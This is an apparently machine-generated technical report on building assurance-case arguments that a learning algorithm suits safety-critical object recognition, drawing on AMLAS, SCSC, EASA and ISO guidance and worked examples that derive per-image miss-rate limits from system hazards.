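# Arguing that a learning algorithm is suitable for safety-critical object recognition

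## Learning algorithms, recognition tasks and assurance cases

Object recognition is the task of assigning a class, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", to an object in sensor data, usually a camera image. Engineers now build most object recognisers by machine learning. They collect labelled images instead of writing rules for what a stop sign looks like. They then run a learning algorithm, a procedure that produces a recogniser from those images. Self-driving cars, autonomous ships and medical scanners use such recognisers, and a recognition error in any of them can injure someone.

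In many safety-critical industries, developers must present an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Much of the evidence for a learned recogniser comes from tests of the finished product, but the assurance case must also justify the choice of learning algorithm, since many others could have run on the same images. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers and regulators, holds in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022) that this choice must not be arbitrary and that the developers' familiarity with a method is not enough to justify it.

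### Learning a function from examples

Supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recognisers, starts from pairs. Each pair (x, y) consists of an input x, here an image, and a label y, here the class that a person gave to the object. To a computer x is a list of numbers. A single HD video frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 6,220,800 of them. In the formulation of Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the training set is

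T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

and every label comes from an unknown function f, so that y = f(x). The aim of training is a second function, h, that approximates f.

The function f has to be learned because nobody can write it down. People can only evaluate it one image at a time, by looking, and the correct label is not always clear. SCSC gives the example of a person walking next to a bicycle, whom one annotator might label a pedestrian and another a cyclist. So f is an idealisation, and disagreements among the people who labelled the data carry over into the safety argument.

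To find h, the developer fixes a formula with adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights, written θ) and a loss function ℓ, which measures how far an output lies from its label. Training then adjusts θ to make the average loss on the training set small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer wants h to generalise, which means that it agrees with f on images outside T. A small L does not guarantee this. A lookup table that stored all n images with their labels would bring L to zero but could not classify an image it had not stored.

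People use the word "algorithm" for different things, and SCSC mostly uses it for the trained model, so it helps to distinguish four terms. The learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns data into a model, including the loss function and the training method. The model family is the type of formula that the procedure fits, such as a decision tree or a convolutional network. A trained model is the fixed function h, with all its numbers set, that a single run of the learning algorithm produces. The software that runs the model is the program in the car that loads those numbers and computes h.

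Evidence about a learning algorithm, a model family, a trained model or a deployed model does not automatically apply to the others. Training usually involves chance (random starting weights, images in random order), so two runs of the same algorithm on the same data produce models with different errors, and testing one does not test the other. The long record of convolutional networks in image recognition is evidence about a model family, but it doesn't show whether a particular training run went well. Test results for a trained model may also not fully apply once it is installed in a vehicle. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that training happens on powerful computers while the aircraft runs the model on constrained hardware, and that subtle discrepancies can arise between the two.

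### Classes, boxes and two kinds of error

A classifier takes an image and returns one class. A detector also finds the objects, so it returns a box and a class for each. Paterson and colleagues describe detection as two conceptual steps, drawing the boxes and then labelling their contents. Some detectors, including YOLO ("you only look once"), do both in a single pass. The researchers chose YOLO for their worked example.

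A recogniser produces a false negative, or miss, when it fails to report a sign that is there, and a false positive when it reports a sign that is not there. It can also confuse classes, such as a 30 mph and a 60 mph limit, or put a real sign in the wrong place, so that a car on the motorway obeys a sign meant for traffic on the exit. For a stop-sign recogniser, mistaking a stop sign for a "give way" sign counts as a miss, and mistaking an advertising board for a stop sign counts as a false positive.

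If the recogniser misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. After a false positive, the car brakes unnecessarily, which risks a rear-end collision or sudden overtaking by the drivers behind. A miss can happen only when a stop sign is present, but a false positive can happen in almost any frame. Developers can also trade one error for the other, because most recognisers output a score, and lowering the threshold on that score reduces misses but increases false positives. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless as a safety measure. If 1 frame in 10,000 contains a stop sign, a recogniser that never reports one is right 99.99% of the time.

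The running example in this report is a fictional car, with invented figures, whose camera recogniser may miss a stop sign in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. An encounter is one approach to one sign, and it spans many images. At 50 km/h the last 80 metres take just under six seconds, in which a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers about 170 frames. The recogniser can fail on some of them and still report the sign early enough for the car to stop. But failures often occur in consecutive frames, because low sun that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next, so a miss rate per frame does not convert simply into a miss rate per encounter.

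### Four model families

Prototype methods store representative examples of each class and give a new image the class of the nearest one. An engineer can look up which example determined the answer. But the answer depends on how distance is measured, and distance between raw pixels is a poor measure because shifting a photograph slightly can put it far from the original.

A decision tree is a chain of yes/no tests on measured features, such as whether more than 30% of a region is red, that ends in a class. A random forest trains many trees, each on a random sample of the data and with a random choice of features at each test, and combines their votes. Single pixels make poor features, so developers usually have to compute better ones from the image first.

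Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights across an image and compute a response at every position. They do this in layers, where early layers respond to edges and later ones to whole shapes. Because the same grid is used at every position, a pattern that appeared in one corner of the training images also produces a response in another corner of a new image. These networks commonly have millions of weights, and a single weight can rarely be interpreted on its own.

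Transformers cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Their attention layers update every patch with a weighted mix of all the patches, and compute the weights from the patches' content. Distant parts of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer on. Transformers build in fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks do, so they usually need more training data or pretraining on another large dataset.

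### The assurance case and its notation

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) treats an argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim, with evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a way of drawing such an argument. It came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. For the fictional car, a small piece of an assurance case might contain these elements:

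| Element | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | The recogniser misses a stop sign in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters |
| Context | Box with rounded sides | List of roads and weather in which the car drives itself |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argument over day and night driving |
| Justification | Oval with a J | Images are noisier at night, so a pooled result could hide a failure there |
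| Solution | Circle | Day and night test results |

A goal is a claim and must be written as a full sentence that can be true or false. A strategy describes the reasoning from a goal to the smaller goals below it. A context sets the scope in which the claim holds, and a justification gives the reason for a step. A solution is a reference to a piece of evidence and makes no claim, so its text is a noun phrase. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of". A solution can support only a goal, so the full drawing needs two more goals between the strategy and the test results, one stating that the limit holds by day and one that it holds by night. Loops are not allowed, because a claim must not end up supporting itself.

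The argument drawn this way does not cover dusk. Its author could add a third goal, or an assumption (an oval with an A, for a statement deliberately left unsupported) that the car never drives itself at dusk. SCSC states that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true. It does let a reviewer find the gap. GSN also allows templates with blanks, and Paterson and colleagues supply a set of them for learned components in a method called AMLAS.

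### Three data sets

A team that builds a recogniser needs labelled images for three purposes. Development data serves for training and tuning. Internal test data stays out of training, and the developers use it to compare candidate models. Verification data stays out of the developers' hands altogether, and the independent check on it begins only when they consider a model fit for release. (Machine-learning practitioners call the tuning part of the development data "validation data". Safety engineers use "validation" for checking that the requirements are the right ones.)

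The data sets are kept separate because every use of a data set makes later scores on it too flattering. Training reduces the loss on the development data, so a good score there is weak evidence of how a model will perform on new data. Choosing the candidate with the best score on the internal test data also inflates that score, though usually by less. Suppose that twenty candidates each have a true miss rate of 1 sign in 100, that the team tests each on 500 encounters, and that misses are independent. Each candidate should miss about five signs, but there is about a 56% chance that at least one will miss no more than one. The team would then pick a candidate that appears at least five times better than it is. To estimate its miss rate without this bias, the team needs data that played no part in the choice.

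SCSC allows the verification data to overlap with the developers' data. This is hard to reconcile with this reasoning, since any shared image may already have helped to shape or select the model. Paterson and colleagues require the verification data to be independent. Putting the files in separate folders isn't enough to achieve this, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and randomly shuffling frames will put near-copies in both datasets. Splitting the data by drive or by place avoids this.

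Verification data should also be harder than ordinary driving. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect it with an adversarial mindset and to over-represent realistic difficulties, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The raw miss rate on this data will probably exceed the rate on the road, so a team checking the fictional car's limit of 1 in 1,000 also needs a representative sample or a way to reweight the harder data.

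### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Safety engineers already have a method for assuring conventional software, and its main standard in aviation is DO-178C. Engineers break a system requirement into detailed requirements, programmers write code for each, and reviewers trace the code back to its requirement. Testers then measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. An instruction such as "if the distance is below 40 metres, brake" has two branches, so full branch coverage takes at least two tests, and an untested branch shows up as a gap in coverage.

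This chain breaks with a neural network. The fictional car has a top-level requirement, the limit of 1 miss in 1,000, which testers can check. But it has no lower-level requirements that set out what a wet, tilted, half-shaded stop sign looks like in pixels. The training data carries that information implicitly, so, as SCSC notes, nobody can review it directly as they would a written requirement. Nor can a reviewer trace a weight to the requirement it serves. Coverage fails too, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can therefore reach 100%, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe.

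The break lies between the top-level requirement and the numbers in the trained model, and it is worse in some places than in others. Decision trees do have branches, and SCSC suggests that the share of each tree's branches that the verification data reaches may be informative. The existing standards also still apply to the program that loads the weights and multiplies them, because it is ordinary software.

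Aviation regulators are still working out what to require of machine learning. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed separate specifications for trustworthy AI. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the notice to 10 November 2025. A joint European and American standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development when Kirov described it in a 2026 keynote abstract, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*. EUROCAE, the European standards body behind it, has listed 31 December 2026 as the target date. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release will cover only the less critical assurance levels, C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

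They also report a disagreement over what the standard should examine. The American regulator, the FAA, worries that the draft emphasizes how developers build a model, when evaluation should focus on the deployed product. This worry applies directly to a justification for choosing one learning algorithm over another, because such a justification is evidence about the development process.

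## The suitability claim and its premises

The suitability claim is that the chosen learning algorithm is appropriate for the safety requirements on the recogniser, the data the developers have or can get, and the constraints of the system, such as the computing power in the car. Because the claim depends on all three, a team that changes the camera or tightens the limit on missed objects has to argue it again, even if the algorithm stays the same. Safety bodies differ in how they word the claim and what evidence they ask for.

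### The AMLAS pattern, goal by goal

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, split the assurance of a learned component into six stages and supply a GSN template for each. Stage 4 covers model learning. Its argument has two branches, one about tests of the model and one about how the developers built it. (The description of the template has no G4.4.)

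| Goal | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G4.1 | The development of the learned model is sufficient | G4.2 and G4.3 |
| G4.2 | The selected model satisfies the safety requirements | Internal test results, with a justification (J4.1) that they are sufficient |
| G4.3 | The development approach is appropriate | G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 |
| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate for the safety requirements and the other constraints | Development log |
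| G4.6 | The developers tuned the model's parameters appropriately | Development log |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate | Development log |

Goal G4.5 is the closest match in AMLAS to the suitability claim, but it is narrower because "type of model" refers only to the model family. AMLAS has no separate goal for the loss function or the training method, so a team would have to justify them under the goals for tuning or process.

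The only evidence under G4.5 is the development log, in which the developers must document and justify every key decision and its effect on performance or robustness. The sample entries from Hawkins and colleagues mostly concern tuning. In one, the developers set a threshold to keep false positives below some number. In another, they stopped training once the loss had stayed nearly constant for ten iterations. The choice of model type may rest on expert knowledge and previous experience of best practice. For images, Hawkins and colleagues give the example that deep neural networks (networks with many layers) have identified objects in video frames before and may therefore suit a car's perception system. This past success is a reason to try a deep network, but it is far from enough to show that one is appropriate for a particular limit on misses.

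The order of work also matters, because a team could follow every step of AMLAS without training more than one type of model. The team first picks a type and then typically creates many candidates of that type by varying the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. The internal tests compare only those candidates, so a team that picked convolutional networks would compare them only with each other. If no candidate meets the requirements, AMLAS directs the team to revisit the data or the requirements. It does not list the type of model among the things to reconsider at that point, although the stage is iterative and the team is free to change it.

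The data argument in Stage 3 has firmer support than G4.5, which rests on reasons without any check. In Stage 3, a justification report backs the claim that the data requirements are sufficient, and validation results back the claim that the data meet them.

### What SCSC and EASA ask for

Objective COM3-1 of SCSC reads in full: "An appropriate algorithm type is used." SCSC lists four types: neural networks, random forests, support vector machines (which separate classes by the boundary with the widest margin) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The first three are model families, but reinforcement learning is a way of training, so "algorithm type" covers two of the meanings of "algorithm".

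SCSC uses words such as "appropriate" to keep its guidance applicable across industries, and it expects anyone who relies on them to describe and justify their interpretation in context. For the fictional car, a team might write that an appropriate algorithm can reach 1 miss in 1,000 encounters on the listed roads, process 30 frames a second on the car's processor, and leave enough of a record to investigate a crash. This gives a reviewer specific criteria to dispute, which the objective alone doesn't really provide.

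SCSC also expects more evidence than AMLAS does. An assurance argument could include theoretical support, such as literature on how useful convolutional networks are for classifying images. It will probably also need empirical arguments, such as a comparison of several algorithms. Developers might also be expected to carry out a structured study of hyperparameter settings, and they should consider how the loss function relates to the behaviour they want. SCSC offers these as examples rather than rules. It concedes that its objectives have a much stronger basis in theory than in practice and are not yet "proven through use".

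AMLAS allows the choice of algorithm to be based on previous experience, while under SCSC, the developers' familiarity with a method is not a sufficient reason. These positions are compatible in principle, since the field's experience with a model family differs from one team's habit of using it. But experience and habit can be hard to tell apart in a development log, because a team that has always used convolutional networks can cite the same literature as a team that considered four options.

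EASA takes another route in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It has sixteen learning-management objectives, LM-01 to LM-16, addressed to the applicant, which is the organisation seeking approval. Seven of them bear on the choice of model family and learning algorithm:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-01 | Describe the model's architecture |
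| LM-02 | Set requirements for, among other things, the selection of model family, learning algorithm and loss function, the model's explainability, and acceptable levels of bias, variance, robustness and stability |
| LM-04 | Give quantified bounds on generalisation |
| LM-07-SL | Account for the trade-off between bias and variance in selecting the model family, and show that training is reproducible |
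| LM-08 | Ensure that the selected model's bias and variance meet the levels set |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm |
| LM-14 | Verify the generalisation bounds on the test data |

The other nine deal with the training environment, the training records, and the testing and description of the trained model.

Bias is the error that remains because a model family is too simple for the task. For example, a decision tree limited to two tests per image will not learn to recognize stop signs, however many images it is trained on. Variance is how much the trained model changes when the training data change, and it tends to be high in families flexible enough to fit random patterns in the sample. EASA wants a family complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance becomes high. It expects applicants to estimate bias and variance on validation data, for example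 by training repeatedly on different subsets.

For LM-08, EASA proposes measuring bias as the mean of the error on the training data and variance as the variance of that error. A lookup table of the training images would score zero on both, even though it cannot generalise. Testing it on the validation data used for LM-07-SL would reveal this, so an applicant needs to meet both objectives.

LM-11 concerns the learning algorithm itself. The applicant has to examine how the trained model changes after replacing some training images, adding noise or wrong labels, or starting from different random weights. If small changes like these produce very different models, evidence about one model is weak evidence about the next.

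Under LM-02, EASA also wants the selection requirements in the planning documents before formal training begins, which makes it harder to invent a reason for the choice after seeing the results. The applicant may still move to a different type of model if the first performs poorly. LM-02 does not apply to ready-made models from a supplier. Neither EASA nor SCSC specifies how large a difference between two algorithms must be to justify preferring one.

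### Legal duties and other standards

Annex IV of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act lists what developers must document in the technical file for a high-risk system. Once those duties apply, the file must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs the developers made to comply. It must also explain why the performance metrics are appropriate. An AMLAS-style development log would supply much of this. Annex IV does not expressly require a comparison with rejected algorithms. The Act applies to aircraft and cars indirectly, through aviation and vehicle law.

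Medical regulators ask for something closer to the suitability claim. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum asks, in its guiding principles of good machine learning practice (2025), that a model be chosen and designed to suit the available data and the device's intended use. The principles are short and non-binding, and manufacturers decide what evidence to provide. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification on safety and artificial intelligence, covers the selection of AI technologies as well as architectural and development measures, and calls for an assurance argument for the AI system.

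In aviation, the duties are still in draft. The 2024 concept paper states that it is not definitive guidance, though EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* describes the formal rulemaking, which responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The task's first product was the notice of November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and incorporate the general framework into the rules for each aviation domain. The second notice was not among the recent AI publications that EASA (2026) listed in September 2026 for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

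The list did include Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and knowledge) and systems that may run without a human present. EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) released the draft for comment in August 2025. The draft's title began "Process Standard", which fits the FAA's complaint that the standard emphasises how developers build a model. Slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in its annual report that June. The target is now the end of 2026, and EUROCAE plans a document of supporting information for 30 June 2027. An applicant in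 October 2026 therefore has no finished European rule or joint standard that specifies what evidence would justify a choice of algorithm.

It is also unclear how hard authorities will press applicants to justify their choice of model. EASA's September paper suggests questions for authorities to ask about the intended function, the data, the verification of the model, the human role and monitoring in service, but none about why the applicant chose this kind of model.

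### Benchmarks, the state of the art and passed tests

Developers often defend an algorithm with a claim that is easily mistaken for one of suitability, such as that it scores best on a benchmark, a shared data set with a fixed scoring rule on which researchers compare models. The score is an average over images that someone else collected, using that person's or another's choice of how to count errors. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that sorts patients with retinal disease into four classes, from urgent referral to observation. Sending an urgent patient to observation is a worse error than calling the case semi-urgent, but both errors lower plain accuracy by the same amount.

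There may be no single best model. In another of their examples, five candidates all exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten classes, and each does best on a different class. Someone has to decide which classes matter more, and the answer may differ between country roads and a city. Safety requirements usually set limits rather than rank algorithms, so the top algorithm in a benchmark can exceed a limit while the one in fifth place stays within them all.

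"State of the art" describes research at a particular date. An algorithm that meets the requirements does not become unsuitable when a better one is published. The failures of the newest method also tend to be the least documented. EASA allows an applicant to choose a simpler model with higher bias, even if it is not the top performer, as long as it meets the performance metrics, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better.

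The claim that a trained model passed its tests is much better evidence, but only about that model. Suppose the team trains ten networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and only one passes. If the team confirms the result on fresh data, the test still counts in favour of that network. But the road authority will eventually introduce a new sign, and the team will have to train again. The successful test doesn't make it likely that the next network will pass. One could object that thorough testing of each new model makes any claim about the algorithm redundant, but that objection belongs in a discussion of testing methods.

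### Whether to learn at all

The team should decide whether it needs a learning algorithm before choosing one. AMLAS allows for this because its first stage states the component's safety requirement without reference to any machine-learning technology. The team can therefore hold a recogniser built without learning to the same requirement as a learned one.

Paterson and colleagues make the usual case for learning, that it handles problems ordinary programming handles badly. However, EASA notes that although most of the proposals it receives use learning, some applicants are moving towards knowledge-based AI, in which engineers write down the rules or facts, because aviation's safety standards are hard to meet with learning.

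The fictional car has at least two alternatives to a learned recogniser. A programmer could write a rule that detects red octagons, but it would be unreliable when paint is faded or branches hang over the sign. The car could also carry a map of every stop sign, which would work in fog and in the dark but would not include a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning. It may be sensible to combine the approaches. If the map covers the permanent signs, the car relies less on the learned recogniser. Hawkins and colleagues say that redundancy from non-learned components may justify a lighter requirement on the learned one. A lighter requirement may make a simpler, more inspectable model family suitable.

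A developer who skips this step can claim only that the algorithm is the right one assuming the car will use learning. The developer could justify using learning by showing that the octagon rule missed 8 signs in 100 in rain, but not by saying that everyone uses deep learning for vision.

### Six premises

None of these documents sets out the suitability claim as a single argument with its premises listed. The following division is this report's own reconstruction, which draws on all of them. The conclusion is that the learning algorithm is appropriate for the safety requirements, the data and the constraints of the system. The premises are:

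1. The requirement is valid: a recogniser that meets it is safe enough in the system that uses it.
2. The algorithm can learn the task to the level the requirement sets.
3. The data fit the algorithm in amount, coverage and quality.
4. The algorithm's typical errors are known, and the system contains them.
5. People can inspect the resulting model and monitor it in use.
6. The developers selected and tested the model soundly.

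Each of the six premises is a matter of degree, so the argument is not a proof. It also doesn't imply that only one algorithm is suitable, since two quite different algorithms could both satisfy all six. The easiest way to see why the argument includes each premise is to remove it and keep the other five.

The suitability claim assumes that the requirements are right. If the fictional car had a limit on misses but none on false positives, a recogniser that reported a stop sign in every frame would meet the limit. An algorithm that reliably produced such a recogniser would count as suitable, even though the car would brake constantly. Improving the algorithm would not fix this, because developers would still be judging it against the wrong requirements. In AMLAS, developers validate the requirements in Stage 2, and Stage 4 takes them as given.

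The algorithm must be able to learn the task, which means that its model family contains a function close enough to the correct labelling and that training can find it. Nearest-prototype matching on raw pixels probably fails the first condition for stop signs. If a team ignores the problem, testing should eventually reveal it, but by then the team has spent its budget and has a strong incentive to loosen the requirement rather than change the algorithm. AMLAS permits a return to the requirements when no candidate passes. This is reasonable if the requirement was wrong, but it is dangerous to loosen a correct requirement so that an unsuitable algorithm can pass.

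**Fit between data and algorithm.** An algorithm that learns the task from ten million images may be useless to a team with ten thousand. The quality of the data matters too. Hawkins and colleagues describe a data set of real and simulated samples, in which the simulated ones include more hazardous situations because these can't be staged safely. The real samples contain sensor noise and the simulated ones contain image artefacts. A very flexible model may fit the noise and artefacts instead of learning what makes a situation hazardous. A less flexible type of model might perform better on the same data, so a team needs to consider its data before choosing an algorithm.

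**Known and contained errors.** The team also has to know how the algorithm tends to fail and what else in the car will catch the failures, because an average miss rate doesn't show where the misses fall. A recogniser could meet the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 on average and still fail every time at one junction, where the sign stands in front of a red shop front. SCSC makes this a separate objective, COM3-2, and its list of typical errors includes overfitting, wrong labels, rare events that the training data under-represent, and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. SCSC also warns that a neural network can be confident and wrong, so ignoring low-confidence outputs does little to contain errors on its own.

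**Inspection and monitoring.** Without this premise, the argument can be correct at release and later become wrong without anyone noticing, because signs fade, cameras age, and a city may switch to a new reflective coating. If the car then runs a stop sign, investigators need to reconstruct what the recogniser received and computed. SCSC points out that having to support investigation of anything from the past 30 days may lead to a different algorithm design than having to cover only 30 seconds. The need for records can therefore rule out an algorithm before anyone has measured its accuracy. SCSC also sees a general tension between explainable behaviour and performance. A small decision tree that any engineer can read is still unsuitable if it misses one sign in fifty.

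**Sound selection and testing.** The other premises concern the algorithm and its surroundings, but a car runs one trained model. If the developers chose that model using a score that overstated its performance, or tuned it on the data they later tested it on, it can be unreliable even though the algorithm is suitable. This can happen without any cheating. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a team that can see the verification data is likely to find techniques that get round the specific samples in it instead of making the model generalise.

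The argument needs premises about the requirement and about testing, even though a team would need both whatever algorithm it chose. An algorithm has to be appropriate for something, and the requirement is one of those things. Tests show whether the algorithm is appropriate. In practice the premises also depend on one another. A team that collects more night-time images changes what the algorithm can learn and how it typically fails, and may then find that a different model family has become the better choice.

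### Whether a log can justify itself

The most obvious objection to G4.5 is that it is circular. The developers who chose the algorithm record in a log why it was a good choice, and the assurance case then cites the log as evidence that it was. This is close to circular in substance, because the log would look much the same if the developers had chosen badly for reasons they believed in. It is not a loop in the sense that GSN forbids, since the log is a solution and makes no claim of its own.

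A log of this kind is very unlikely to turn out unfavourable. Unlike a test, which can fail, a developer's attempt to justify a decision the team has already made will nearly always produce a justification. The developer's authorship is not a problem in itself, since every engineering rationale comes from engineers and an interested person can still give a good reason.

Independent review is the natural response, but the guidance mostly applies it to things other than the choice of model type. AMLAS calls for independence in verification, and Hawkins and colleagues say that a more critical model may need separate teams or even separate organisations. Those verifiers examine the trained model, not the reasons for choosing its type. EASA's objective QA-01 requires quality and process assurance, with a suitable level of independence, over the whole development to confirm that the applicant met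 the process objectives and carried out the planned activities. That would catch a missing rationale but might not catch a poor one. To judge the choice itself, a reviewer needs to know machine learning well enough to suggest an alternative and have the authority to make the team try it.

An author could expose the weak step with an assurance claim point, which Paterson and colleagues include among GSN's symbols. This small mark on part of an argument refers the reader to a separate argument about how much confidence that part deserves. The author could put one on the arrow between G4.5 and the log, then argue that the log is adequate evidence, for example because an outside reviewer checked the literature or another team repeated the comparison. The mark adds no evidence, but it shows that the step needs justification. If the same developers write the second argument too, the same complaint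 applies to it.

Recording the arguments against the choice takes less work. Version 3 of the GSN standard includes an extension for drawing challenges to claims, so the case can show an objection next to the goal it disputes. For the fictional car, someone might object under G4.5 that a transformer would use context from the whole scene and so cope better with half-hidden signs. The team then has to answer, perhaps by pointing out that it has too few images to train one, and a reviewer can check the number. A developer could enter only weak objections, but letting people outside the team add their own and keeping unanswered ones visible would counter this.

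All of these replies work better when the log refers to work that another person can repeat. A team could commit in its planning documents to three model families and a rule for rejecting any of them, then train all three and keep the data, the code and the random seeds (the numbers that make a random process repeatable). A sceptical reviewer could then rerun the comparison. This combines the empirical comparison that SCSC expects with the planning that EASA insists on, and it gives G4.5 evidence from a comparison that the chosen family could have lost. A team could still abuse this by spending six months tuning its favourite network and one afternoon on the random forest it is compared with, so the log should also record how much time and computing the team spent on each family.

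## The requirement the algorithm is judged against

Developers derive the fictional car's limit of 1 missed stop sign in 1,000 encounters from a hazard of the whole car, a crash caused by a missed stop sign. Suppose they tolerate one such crash per 10 million kilometres, the car meets a stop sign every 10 kilometres, and 1 missed sign in 1,000 leads to a crash because most junctions are empty when the car reaches them. The car then encounters 1 million stop signs in 10 million kilometres. It can miss 1,000 of them before the expected number of crashes reaches one, so the limit is 1 in 1,000. In a city where 1 missed sign in 100 leads to a crash, the limit would tighten to 1 in 10,000.

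*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) applies similar reasoning to highway driving. It combines the share of time a car spends in each of three speed ranges with the probability of a potentially dangerous traffic situation in each. Its figures give an overall probability of about 0.2, so roughly one severe perception error in five could become a vehicle failure. Severe perception errors can therefore be allowed about five times as often as vehicle failures. The calculation assumes that misses don't depend on speed, which may not hold entirely, according to the paper.

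### From a crash to a missed frame

Published safety cases for automated cars tended to lack this derivation when Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, reviewed them. One template paired a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles with a claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. Nothing in it showed how the 87% affects the crashes. Salay and colleagues proposed a linking argument to fill this gap. It has five steps:

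1. Set a bound on the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash due to misperception, assuming that everything else in the car works as designed.
2. Divide the bound among hazards, like a budget. Each hazard combines a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Part of the budget stays in reserve for hazards that nobody listed.
3. For each hazard, write the probability of a crash as a product: P(scenario) × P(error sequence, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both).
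4. Split the probability of the error sequence by conditions that affect perception but not driving, such as lighting, and weight each condition by how often it occurs.
5. Express the error sequence in terms of errors on single frames, which testers can measure.

Their worked example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The detector, PointPillars, looks for objects in the point clouds of a lidar (a laser distance sensor) ten times a second. A separate tracker remembers each object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. From physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that at 40 km/h an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can be enough to cause a crash in the worst case. The detector therefore has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times during an approach of at most 55 frames. They measured the miss rate on KITTI, a public driving data set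 recorded in Germany, and treated crowded scenes as a separate condition:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with 99% margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Highest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the shares gives about 1 in 10,000 per approach. If there is a stopped vehicle at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, the bound for this hazard is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame of driving.

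Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of that bound, even though the detector missed fewer vehicles in them. Their share is large because the sample has only 67 frames, which makes the margin wide. A team with this result should collect more crowded scenes before looking for a better algorithm.

The bound also looks safer than it is, because a frame lasts only a tenth of a second. At one approach every 500 metres, one crash per 10,000 approaches is one crash per 5,000 kilometres. Salay and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions, such as a crash after every sequence of 14 misses, so this is an upper bound rather than a forecast. The example calculates a crash rate from measured errors without setting an acceptable limit, and no manufacturer could accept this rate as one.

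The argument is useful for comparing algorithms because most of it doesn't depend on the detector. To evaluate a replacement for PointPillars, a team would repeat the frame measurements on the same test data and recompute the bounds that depend on them.

### From an allowed failure rate to a miss rate per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) instead works down from the system's safety requirement. Its example is an aircraft with a forward-facing camera and a convolutional network that looks for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. If the network finds one, the system warns the crew. The pilots are also watching for signs, so safety engineers classify a missing warning as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows up to once per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier assessment gave missed signs a share of this allowance, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation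 (1 in 5,000). Pai keeps that figure.

The network examines n = 12 images of each sign, and each result is either a hit or a miss. Conventional software then confirms the sign if at least x of the 12 are hits. Confirmation fails once there are y = n − x + 1 misses. If every image has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the probability of failing to confirm a sign is

P(fail) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = y to n

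where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from n. Pai sets x = 6, so seven misses cause a failure. P(fail) then reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai requires p ≤ 0.1 to leave a margin. At p = 0.1 the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. A limit of 1 in 5,000 on the system has become a limit of 1 in 10 on the network.

The value of p depends heavily on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, requiring only five hits would allow the network to miss about 17% of images, while requiring seven would allow about 8%. A team could make a weaker algorithm acceptable by changing one number in ordinary software, but this would probably cause more false warnings. Pai's model leaves out false positives, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

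Pai also connects the limit to learning theory. A model's generalisation error is its expected loss on new inputs. If each miss counts as a loss of 1 and each hit as 0, the generalisation error on images of signs equals the miss probability. The limit of 0.124 therefore also applies to generalisation error, which theorists try to bound for whole classes of algorithms.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

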